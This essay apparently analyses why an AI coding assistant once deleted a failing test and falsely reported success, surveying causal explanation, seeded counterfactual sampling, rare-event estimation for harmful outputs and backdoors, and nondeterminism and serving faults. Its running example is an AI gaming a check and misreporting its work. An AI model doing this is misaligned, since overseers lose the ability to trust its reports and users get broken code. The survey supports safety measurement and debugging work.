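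Woodward still thinks that improbable events can have explanations. In the standard philosophical example, paresis, a late form of syphilis, develops in only about a quarter of untreated patients, but nobody gets it without syphilis. Jones's untreated syphilis explains his paresis because he would not have developed paresis without it. Smith's untreated syphilis doesn't explain why he stayed free of paresis, although that was the more probable outcome. In the same way, the failing test helps to explain the deletion, even if the probability was 2 in a million, because the assistant could not have deleted a failing test if none had failed.

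The case is less clear if the event could have happened anyway. Woodward imagines that another cause gives Jones a 10% risk of paresis and that syphilis raises it to 35%. If Jones then developed paresis, nobody could say for certain that syphilis caused it. The company's example is similar, because the assistant sometimes deletes tests without a special context. But if a special context raises the probability of deletion from 2 in a million to 30%, there is very little doubt that it caused a deletion that follows.

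The argument that a rare draw has no explanation therefore fails even if Woodward is right about probabilities. Facts such as the failing test explain part of what happened without making it likely. Hicks and Wilson (2021), in *How chance explains*, argue for a similar position in a different way. They hold that the circumstances of a random process (the "setup") explain its outcome, and that the probability explains why the setup can do so. If the setup doesn't guarantee the outcome, the explanation is only partial, and for a truly random process no further fact could complete it.

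### Why this output and not the usual one?

The manager may accept all this and still ask why the assistant deleted the test instead of fixing the code. The answer depends on whether the manager is comparing this session with other sessions or with other ways it could have gone.

If the deletion came from a special context, that context explains why it happened in this session and not in one of the other 199,999. But 70% of sessions with the same context would end without a deletion, so the context does not fully explain why this session ended with one. If the deletion was a rare draw in an ordinary context, this session may not have differed from the others in any relevant way.

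Hicks and Wilson accept that often nothing explains why a random process had one outcome rather than another. But they think the setup can explain why an improbable outcome occurred rather than not occurring. Their example is a sample of bohrium, an element with a half-life of about a minute, that has not decayed after several hours. They say the setup made this possible, and there may be no better explanation. Their distinction is hard to apply to the assistant, because if it does not delete the test, it does one of the usual things, such as repairing the code or reporting that it couldn't. Explaining why it deleted the test rather than not deleting it would therefore also require explaining why it deleted the test rather than doing one of the usual things.

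Woodward's principle is that the same circumstances can't explain both an outcome and its opposite. The weights and the context were compatible with both a deletion and a repair, so they can't explain why one happened rather than the other. Unless the computation had a fault, only the sequence of random numbers could have made the difference.

### What a recorded seed adds

Computers usually produce the random numbers used for sampling with a deterministic program, which always gives the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed. Railton's account therefore doesn't strictly apply to most language models, because he holds that chance cannot explain anything that does not happen by chance. He says the same about roulette wheels and dice if they are really deterministic. Hicks and Wilson, however, think that probabilities can partly explain an outcome at one level of description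 even when an underlying deterministic process fully explains it.

If the company recorded the seed, rerunning the session should reproduce the deletion word for word, although small numerical differences between machines can prevent this. The weights, context, settings and seed would together give the company a complete set of causes for the output. It could also answer the manager's question. If the risk in that context was 2 in a million, only about two seeds in a million lead to a deletion, and this session happened to get one of them.

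But knowing the seed does not help predict other runs. In a different context, the tokens have different probabilities, so the same random numbers select different text. Banning that seed would prevent only an exact repeat of the session. The risk of future deletions depends on the share of seeds that lead to a deletion in each context. That share is $P(b\mid x)$, and the company can estimate it by replaying the context with new seeds. It would not help to treat the seed as part of the context. The model would then be as deterministic as the picture classifier, and every rare draw would become a rare context, but nobody could recognise the dangerous contexts in advance.

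Recorded random numbers do make another kind of question possible: what would the model have written if the context had been different but the luck had been the same? Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, and Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, answer it with a method of sampling called the Gumbel-max trick. The sampler adds a random number $g_i$ to the score of each token and picks the token with the highest total:

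$$\text{next token}=\arg\max_i\left(\frac{z_i}{T}+g_i\right)$$

If the numbers $g_i$ are drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. Fixing these numbers determines the whole output for a given context. Researchers can then change the context and reuse the same numbers.

Chatzi and colleagues point out that reusing the seed does not reproduce the same random numbers when a run restarts from the middle of an answer. The generator begins again with its first number, while the original run had already used many numbers by that point. They therefore store the generator's state at every step. In one test, a Llama model had written a story about a Captain Lyra. They kept the first sentence but changed her name in it to Maeve, then had the model rewrite the rest using the same random numbers. The new story began exactly like the old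 one apart from the name, but later turned into a different story with a happy ending, because the new name had changed the probabilities enough to alter the text. If nobody stored the numbers, Ravfogel and colleagues' method can sample sets of numbers that would have produced the observed text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to student writing, where changing the target score in the prompt produces a weaker or stronger version of the same piece.

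The answer to such a question depends on both the model's probabilities and how the sampler works. Suppose that at one step the assistant can repair the code, delete the test or report the problem. The sampler gives each option a segment of the interval from 0 to 1 and draws 0.52 as its random number. The company then rewords one of the project files, which changes the probabilities.

| Next token | Original probability | Original segment | New probability | New segment |
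|---|---|---|---|---|
| repair | 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 to 0.60 |
| delete | 0.20 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.60 to 0.85 |
| report | 0.30 | 0.70 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 to 1 |

The number 0.52 originally fell in the segment for deletion. After the change, it falls in the segment for repair, so with this sampler the new wording would have saved the test. But a Gumbel-max sampler with the same probabilities would pick deletion again if it had picked it originally, because the probability of deletion grew by a larger factor than that of either alternative. Over many runs, both samplers would produce the same statistics, and in both the new wording raises the probability of deletion at this step from 20% to 25%.

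## Estimating how rare a behaviour is

After 300 clean replays, the company still can't tell whether the probability of a deletion in the recorded context is one in 1,000 or one in a million. The same problem arises whenever a probability is well below 1/n, where n is the number of runs, because the count is then almost always zero. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a count of zero is not even enough to distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

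Counting stays expensive even when there are a few hits, meaning runs that show the behaviour. The typical relative error of a count is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

which is one divided by the square root of the expected number of hits. An error of 10% takes about 100 hits, and at one in a million that means 100 million replays. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate small probabilities from far fewer runs.

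### Importance sampling

Importance sampling takes its runs from a substitute model in which the behaviour is common, and then corrects for the substitution. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of a run $y$ under the original model and $q(y)$ its probability under the substitute. Let $1_b(y)$ be 1 if the run shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying and dividing by $q(y)$ leaves the probability of the behaviour unchanged:

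$$P(b)=\sum_y p(y)\,1_b(y)=\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,1_b(y)$$

The last expression is an average over the substitute's runs, with each hit weighted by $p(y)/q(y)$. To estimate it, a researcher samples n runs from the substitute, adds up the weights of the hits and divides by n. This requires the token probabilities of both models, which customers who use a model over the internet often can't get. The substitute must also be able to produce every hit that the original can.

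Suppose a deletion has a probability of one in a million under the assistant and one in ten under a substitute. The average weight of a hit is the ratio of these probabilities, or 1 in 100,000. A thousand runs of the substitute give about 100 hits, whose weights add up to about 0.001. Dividing by the 1,000 runs gives an estimate of about one in a million. If all hits had the same weight, the typical error would be about 9%, and plain sampling would need roughly 110 million runs to match it.

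The weights are rarely so even. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to delete the whole test file or to keep the file and cut out the test. The substitute deletes the file in one run out of ten but cuts out the test in only one out of 100,000. A sample of a thousand runs usually contains no run where the test is cut out, so the estimate is half the true value. About one in 100 such samples does contain one, and its weight of 0.05 makes the estimate 50 times too high. The method is right on average, but almost every estimate is too low, and nothing in the sample shows the error.

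Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. It gets worse as runs get longer, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differed by only 2% at each token, always in the same direction, the ratio after 500 tokens would be about 20,000.

### Rare contexts

In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the model always picked its top-scoring token, so an output was rare only because the inputs that produced it were rare. They used three very small language models and eight sources of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. For each source, they chose 256 target tokens and asked how often the model would produce each one next. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found these by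 running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per source, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 model calls.

For importance sampling, they replaced the source of inputs instead of the model. One version favours input tokens that tend to raise the target's score, and treats each position separately. Another takes a random walk, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score, so it can find combinations of tokens that together raise the score. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones. Both require the probability of every input under the original source. That is easy to calculate for tokens drawn independently at random, but nobody knows it for the messages and files of real customers.

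Importance sampling also fails if the search never finds a hit. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of Wu and Hilton's work there, gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code derived from its input. Finding an input with a chosen hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because the outputs behave as if random.

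Wu and Hilton's alternative, activation extrapolation, works without finding any input that makes the model produce the target token. Their main version records the activations just before the final scores for many random inputs and splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 records yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. This assumes that the two parts are independent, which is stronger than uncorrelated. In the tests, the method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

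*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports calculations that use no samples and outperform sampling by a growing margin as the probability falls. However, the networks had random weights and were much simpler than a language model.

Which method looks best depends partly on how researchers score the errors. If $r$ is the true probability divided by the estimate, Wu and Hilton's penalty is $r-\ln r-1$. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high only 1.4. An estimate of zero costs infinitely much, and importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton got around this by first adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those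 in practice. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, their own penalty is

$$\int_{p}^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and $\alpha$ sets how much larger the penalty is for guessing too low than too high. With $\varepsilon=0$, $\alpha=2$ gives Wu and Hilton's penalty, and $\alpha=1.5$ gives tenfold overestimates and tenfold underestimates the same penalty.

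Parulekar and Liu also propose an estimator that reaches the rare event in stages. It starts with a population of artificial activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones. At each stage it discards those in which the target token is furthest from having the top score, then copies and varies the rest. If a tenth of the population survives each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million. When errors in both directions were penalised about equally, this method beat activation extrapolation on two of the three models and performed about as well on the other. When low estimates were penalised much more heavily, activation extrapolation did better because its estimates tended to be too high. That bias might suit a company deciding whether to release a model, but not one trying to explain a single deletion, because an inflated estimate would lead it to wrongly blame the context.

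Deployed models meet many contexts and also sample their outputs, so both kinds of rarity matter. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, first estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful output. They then forecast how high the largest of these probabilities will be among many more queries. For a query with probability $p$ they compute the score

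$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

and assume that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ falls in a straight line as $\psi$ rises. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

A made-up example with only two points shows how the forecast works. Suppose one query in 10 has a probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 100 has a probability of at least $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, and under the assumption it falls to two thirds of its previous value each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The riskiest of 1,000 queries should then have a probability of about 1 in 460, the riskiest of 10,000 about 1 in 60, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 15.

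Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 test queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other wording of the same information. The forecasts also depend on later queries resembling the test queries, so they would not account for the new customer whose old code is full of notes calling tests obsolete.

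### Rare draws in one context

The company needs the probability of a deletion in one context, its recorded session. Angell and colleagues estimate such probabilities for harmful requests, using importance sampling with a steered copy of the model as the substitute. They record the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples and take the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes makes harmful answers more common. Strong steering produces more harmful answers but makes the importance weights less even, so they also mix the original model's probabilities into the substitute's, or switch to the original model after the first tokens. They chose the settings that worked best on a tenth of the requests.

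Their estimates largely agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For probabilities around one in 10,000, 500 samples were enough. At that rate, a substitute that produced hits in one run out of ten, all with the same weight, would need about 1,000 times fewer samples, so uneven weights probably reduce the saving a lot. The experiments covered single answers from models that do not reason before answering. In a coding session, the product of ratios would cover many more tokens, although the tools' responses would cancel out because they don't depend on which model issued the command.

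Steering needs examples of the behaviour, which are hard to find when it is very rare. Yang and colleagues instead retrain a copy of the model to raise a score that increases as an output gets closer to the behaviour. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original and tightens when the sample weights become too uneven. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For the presence of particular tokens, at probabilities below one in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the retraining. But with 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, about one estimate in 20 was typically wrong by a factor of 16 or more.

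Dorman and colleagues do without a substitute model in their study of hard-to-read children's stories. They use transition path sampling, a technique that chemists and physicists developed for rare changes in molecules. It starts from an ordinary completion of a fixed prompt, cuts it at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version according to its score $\phi$, here a readability formula. For completions of equal length, the probability of accepting it is

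$$\min\left(1,\;e^{\,s(\phi_{\text{new}}-\phi_{\text{old}})}\right)$$

where $s$ is the strength of the bias. At a strength of 0.5, the procedure always accepts a higher score and accepts a score 2 points lower 37% of the time. Accepting some steps backwards keeps the search from getting stuck. Repeating this hundreds of thousands of times, at gradually increasing strengths, leads to texts that the model almost never writes. A final calculation removes the bias and recovers the original probabilities.

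Transition path sampling reached texts orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling did, with about 400 million tokens generated for each approach. Doubling the number of steps changed some of the most extreme estimates by almost their own size, so only their order of magnitude is likely to be right. The method also needs a score that rises gradually, as a readability score does. A test is either deleted or not, so the company would have to invent a measure of how close a session came to deleting one. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known probabilities, it found no hits for those rarer than about one in 100,000.

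A third approach copies promising runs while the model is still writing them. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many runs of the original model and pause them at intervals. They use the model's activations to group the unfinished texts, then copy texts in sparse groups and drop some from crowded ones. A text that stands for 1 in 1,000 runs might become ten copies that each stand for 1 in 10,000. The estimate is right on average even if the activations predict the outcome badly, but poor grouping wastes computation.

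### Blending and amplifying models

Developers usually have earlier versions of a model, and the differences between versions can make a rare behaviour common enough to study. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the internals of neural networks, compares a model's token scores before and after a round of training and exaggerates the change:

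$$z_{\text{amplified}}=z_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{after}}-z_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose training moved a token that starts a deletion from 10 points below the top token to 8 points below it. Its probability would still be only about 1 in 3,000. With $\alpha=3$, amplification adds another 6 points, so the token is 2 points below the top and has a probability of about 1 in 8. The software recomputes the scores of both versions after every token, so the change builds up over a whole run.

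Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a troubled marriage, the model gave harmful advice in about 1 in 10,000 runs. Amplification with $\alpha=0.3$ raised this to 1 in 30. In a model with a backdoor, amplification made the planted output 100 times more common, even without the trigger. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites a section on amplification in the system card, or safety document, that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

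Amplified runs give researchers many examples to read, but the behaviour's frequency in these runs greatly overstates its real rate, and Goodfire does not offer the method as a way to measure prevalence. An amplified model may also arrive at a deletion through steps that the ordinary model hardly ever takes.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, use a similar blend of scores to estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs, a method they call logit path extrapolation. They start with Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a variant whose tendency to refuse has been removed. They blend the two models' scores in different proportions to create a series of intermediate models. As the original's share rises, the logarithm of the rate of harmful answers falls in roughly a straight line, at least once the rate is below 50%. They measure the rate in blends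 where it is still high, then extend the line to estimate the rate for the original model.

If harmful answers made up 10% of runs at an equal blend and 1% at a 60% share of the original, the line would reach one in a million at 100%. Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors. If the second rate were really 1.25%, the line would end at about three in a million, and 100 runs are too few to distinguish 1% from 1.25%. Using more blends helps only if the line stays straight, which no theory guarantees.

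Their figure of up to 30 times fewer runs is for sorting prompts, not for estimating each prompt's rate accurately. They took prompts that had produced no harmful answer in 100 runs and tried to predict which would produce at least one in 100,000. Plain sampling needed up to 30 times as many runs to sort the prompts equally well. Their method also beat importance sampling, but the substitute used there was the variant without refusals, and it lacked the tuning that Angell and colleagues had found important.

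Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need labelled runs from only one amplified model. In their main example, a version of Qwen3-8B has learned to compare secret codes in a way that doesn't leak information through timing. On rare occasions it writes an ordinary, unsafe comparison. They reverse the effect of this training, and go further, until the failure is common. The slope of the line then comes from the failures themselves:

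$$\frac{d\ln P(\alpha)}{d\alpha}=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\ln p_\alpha(y)}{d\alpha}\;\middle|\;y\text{ is a failure}\right]$$

The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing runs, so its proportional change is the average proportional change among those runs. Calculating this average takes almost no extra computation because both models' token probabilities are already available for each sampled run. In the main example, 1,024 runs at one setting included 124 failures, which were enough to estimate one point on the line and its slope.

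Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, for probabilities down to about one in 100,000. Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to the same runs. It was more accurate than extending the line for short expressions, where the failure took a single form. For longer pieces of code that could fail in several ways, its estimates were sometimes far off, as in the example of the two ways to remove a test, so extending the line was safer.

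| Method | Source of rarity | What it relies on | Range of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Contexts | Known input probabilities and a search that finds hits | Single tokens, down to 1 in a billion |
| Activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | Contexts | Independence between parts of the activations | Same |
| Staged search through activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Contexts | A fitted distribution of activations | Same |
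| Extreme-value forecasts (Jones and colleagues) | Both | Similar queries later on and a straight-line tail | Up to about 1,000 times the test size |
| Transition path sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | Draws | A gradual score | Compared with 4.2 million ordinary samples |
| Steered substitute (Angell and colleagues) | Draws | Examples of the behaviour | Compared with 10,000 samples per request |
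| Retrained substitute (Yang and colleagues) | Draws | A gradual score for training | Down to 1 in a billion |
| Logit path extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | Draws | A less safe variant and a log-linear trend | Compared with 100,000 runs per prompt |
| One amplified batch (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Draws | Two versions of the model and a log-linear trend | Down to about 1 in 100,000 |

### From a rate to one deletion

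If the company has an earlier version of its assistant that deletes tests more readily, it can use that version to try to estimate the risk of deletion in the recorded context. An estimate close to the average of 5 in a million would suggest that the deletion was a rare draw. An estimate of one in 1,000 would suggest that the context raised the risk, but the company still wouldn't know which part of the context was responsible.

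A rate measured in the recorded context might also be far too low for a similar session in which the customer phrased the same request differently. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and they estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would answer it harmfully about once in a million runs. For one rewording, the estimate was 19%. They picked out the most harmful of the 25 versions, which exaggerates the contrast, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common.

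A rate also combines all the ways the behaviour can occur. Even if most of the substitute's deletions follow a long series of failed repairs, the recorded deletion may have happened differently, and only the record of that session can show how it happened.

An extremely low estimate would be the most surprising result. If the probability of a deletion were one in a trillion in every session, the chance of seeing one in 200,000 sessions would be 1 in 5 million. The company should then doubt that the deletion was a rare draw. The substitute may have missed the route that the assistant took, or the record may differ from what the assistant received. The computation in that session may also have failed to produce the scores that the weights normally give.

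## Numerical variation and faults in serving

Clean replays can't rule out a fault in the original computation. If a machine made a temporary error during the recorded session, a replay on a healthy machine won't reproduce it, and the replay will look the same as it would if a rare draw had caused the behaviour. The company therefore has to examine the computation itself, starting with the small numerical differences that occur even when nothing is broken.

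### Rounding and batches

At temperature zero, which amounts to greedy decoding, the same weights and input ought to give the same text every time. Often they don't, because computers round. They store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and this makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

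$$(100+0.4)+0.4\;\to\;100+0.4\;\to\;100$$

$$100+(0.4+0.4)\;\to\;100+0.8\;\to\;101$$

In the first line, each 0.4 is too small to change the 100. In the second, the two small numbers together are just large enough to change it. A language model performs billions of additions for every token.

The unpredictable timing of parallel cores in a graphics processor (GPU) is a common explanation for the changing order, but not the main cause. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time. Some software libraries do add numbers in the order in which they arrive, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes, but the computation from context to scores normally involves no such additions.

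The order of addition changes because of other users' requests. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and its kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, divide up the work according to the size of the batch. In a large batch, one core can add up all the numbers for one request. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so several cores each add up part of the sum and then combine the results. A request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is, even though no text passes from one request to another.

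Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The weights and context were the same each time, and there was no random sampling. The two tokens presumably had almost equal scores, so rounding decided between them.

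Such flips are uncommon, but the texts diverge quickly afterwards. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time and then again on a busy server. The first few hundred tokens typically matched between runs. After the first difference, most answers had almost no matching tokens before the next difference.

Rounding is unlikely to have directly caused the test's deletion. To raise the probability of one token from 2 in a million to 30%, its score would have to rise by about 12 points relative to the alternatives, and rounding normally shifts scores only slightly. However, rounding could change the outcome of a close choice earlier in the session, such as how to begin a repair, and the new text could lead to unusual behaviour. In this way, rounding acts like another source of random numbers. Replays on a busy server include this effect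 because each one shares its batch with different requests, but replays on a quiet test machine may not.

Rounding is a bigger problem when trying to reproduce the session word for word from its seed. If rounding gave each token a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, a run of 5,000 tokens would have about a 39% chance of at least one change.

### What exact repetition costs

Engineers can prevent these differences with batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the kernels were slower. When Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short answers with a smaller Qwen model, ordinary software took 26 seconds, the lab's first batch-invariant version took 55, and an improved version took 42.

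Gond and colleagues found a larger loss in SGLang, a widely used serving program. With 11 requests at once, its deterministic mode cut the speed from 931 tokens per second to 415, even if only one user needed a reproducible answer. Their alternative generates text at full speed, then recomputes recent tokens in blocks of a fixed size and starts again from the first token that doesn't match. More than half of the requests needed no correction. More simply, *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed size. Language models now also write and optimise kernels, and *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) makes batch invariance a condition for accepting their code.

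Other things vary besides batch size. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls a system deterministic if the same model, deployment configuration, prompt and sampler state always give scores identical to the last bit. The paper tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and another popular program, vLLM, in two configurations each. Three of the four configurations passed every test with a Llama model, but all four had mismatches in every kind of test with Gemma3-4B, a small Google model.

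Qin and colleagues compared the scores a model computed while writing a text token by token with the scores it computed when given the same text as a prompt. In one SGLang configuration with the Llama model, only 3 of 384 pairs matched exactly. A replay that starts halfway through a session makes the same switch, so its first scores may differ slightly from those of the original run. Their own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons, and a computer-checked proof covers its scheduling and its selected kernels. However, a system can meet their definition of determinism and be wrong, because a bug could produce the same incorrect scores every time.

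### Faults in the serving system

Faults in serving can do much more damage than the rounding differences that occur in normal operation. Developers have described several faults that users at first mistook for a change in the model. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which covers bugs that affected its Claude models in August and September of that year.

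One bug sent short requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for very long contexts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server ("sticky" routing), so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

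Another bug came from a wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a Thai greeting could appear in the middle of an English answer, or an obvious syntax error could appear in code.

The remaining bug affected the choice of token. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and a compiler error sometimes made that method return completely wrong ones. This happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Engineers had exposed the problem by removing an earlier workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

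Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the evaluations were too noisy. A fault that hits 0.8% of requests can lower the score on a set of single questions by at most 0.8 percentage points, whereas the typical random error on 1,000 questions is about 1.4 points for a model that gets 70% right. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. User reports eventually prompted the investigation. Engineers reproduced the compiler error with a short program that failed on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors.

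OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format. The bug led to sequences of tokens unlike those the model normally handles, and the model sometimes switched language mid-sentence. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The model may well have given the foreign words a high probability because of the strange text before them.

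Some faults appear only under load. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news summary of the Chinese developer's 2026 account, describes reports of garbled text, repetition and odd characters from its GLM-5 models. The company's engineers couldn't reproduce these faults locally. When they simulated live traffic and increased the load, 3 to 5 requests in 10,000 went wrong. The main cause was a conflict over the cache, the memory where a server keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens. The system could reuse part of this memory before data from a previous request had finished arriving there. Replaying requests without that load would not have reproduced the fault, however many times the engineers tried.

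These rates are far higher than one in 200,000. If a fault like Zhipu's affected 4 in 10,000 of the company's sessions, about 80 of the 200,000 sessions would be faulty, compared with one deletion. Most faulty sessions would presumably contain gibberish rather than a tidy deletion followed by a false report. But if just one in 200 of them ended in a deletion, faults would cause about 0.4 deletions in 200,000 sessions, as many as an ordinary risk of 2 in a million per session.

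A bug can also change a model's input while the computation itself works correctly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from spring 2026. After a session had been idle for an hour, the software was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, but it did so on every later turn. Claude therefore went on working without a record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The scores were correct for the context the model received. Replaying the full conversation would have supplied a different context and might not have reproduced the problem.

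### Hardware errors

Sometimes the chip itself produces a wrong result without any warning, an error called silent data corruption. Such errors are rare on any one chip but become non-negligible across the huge clusters that run language models, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). Error-correcting codes, which protect stored data, don't catch all of them (*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, 2026). The errors can also come from a permanent defect. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), such a defect may show up only at certain temperatures, voltages or workloads, so a chip can pass a test and later fail it.

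Much of the evidence comes from errors that researchers deliberately introduced. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* used three million hours of simulator time to study how faults in a data-centre GPU distort its results. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) injected errors while models were generating text and measured how vulnerable different types of instruction were. These experiments show what an error does once it occurs, but not how often errors occur in a real data centre, so the company can't use them to work out the odds that hardware caused its deletion.

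Checking the weights file would not help much. An error during the calculation does not change the weights. An error in the chip's working copy of the weights could affect every answer from that chip until someone reloads them, but the file on disk would still have the correct hash.

### Telling a fault from a rare draw

Faults tend to cluster, whereas rare draws don't depend on which server handles the session. If the company spreads its sessions evenly over 100 servers, two unrelated incidents have a 1 in 100 chance of falling on the same server, and three have a 1 in 10,000 chance. A single deletion can't form a cluster, but the company can look for other oddities, such as stray characters or broken syntax, on the same server at around the same time. It should count different customers separately, because sticky routing can also create a cluster by repeatedly sending one customer's unusual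 files to the same server. The Codex team made this kind of search possible by linking each user report to the hardware that had handled the request. It also ran evaluations on every type of hardware, found slightly worse results on some older machines, and removed those machines.

The company can also run the recorded text through a correctly working copy of the model and check the probability of each token, which takes far less computation than generating new runs. Some tokens are too improbable to attribute to chance. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, those with a probability below $10^{-20}$ have a combined probability of at most $10^{-15}$ at each step. Across 200,000 sessions of 5,000 tokens each, the expected number of such tokens is at most $10^{-6}$, so finding one points to a fault or an inaccurate record.

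Top-p sampling makes the test stricter. Anthropic typically sets p to 0.99 or 0.999, which removes the least probable tokens. Under either setting, if the top token has nearly all the probability, a token 12 points below it could appear only if something had gone wrong. A deletion with a probability of one in 200,000 would have to come from several moderately unlikely tokens, such as three at about 1.7% each.

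The comparison is more informative if the server saved each token's probability when it generated the text. For the tokens that began the deletion, the company would expect to find the following:

| Cause | Probability saved by the server | Probability from a healthy copy | Does the saved random number select the token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare draw | Low | About the same | Yes |
| Fault in computing the scores | Usually high | Much lower | Yes |
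| Fault in choosing the token | Any | About the same | Usually not |
| Context that makes deletion likely | High | High | Yes |

An incomplete record of the context can look just like a fault in computing the scores. If the server dropped part of the conversation, as Claude Code did, the healthy copy receives text that the original model never did. The company therefore needs the exact tokens that reached the model, not just the conversation the customer saw. Tibo's team compared these tokens across several months of software versions and found two extra newlines around the tool description, which turned out to be harmless.

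To replay an output exactly, the company would have to save the tokens, the version of the weights, the decoder settings, the state of the random number generator, the tools' responses, and the versions of the serving software and its kernels. It would also need the type of chip, the size of each batch, and how the server had divided up the prompt and used its cache, unless the system guarantees that these make no difference. Looking for clusters also requires knowing which server handled each request and when, though neither affects the calculation.

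## Hidden triggers

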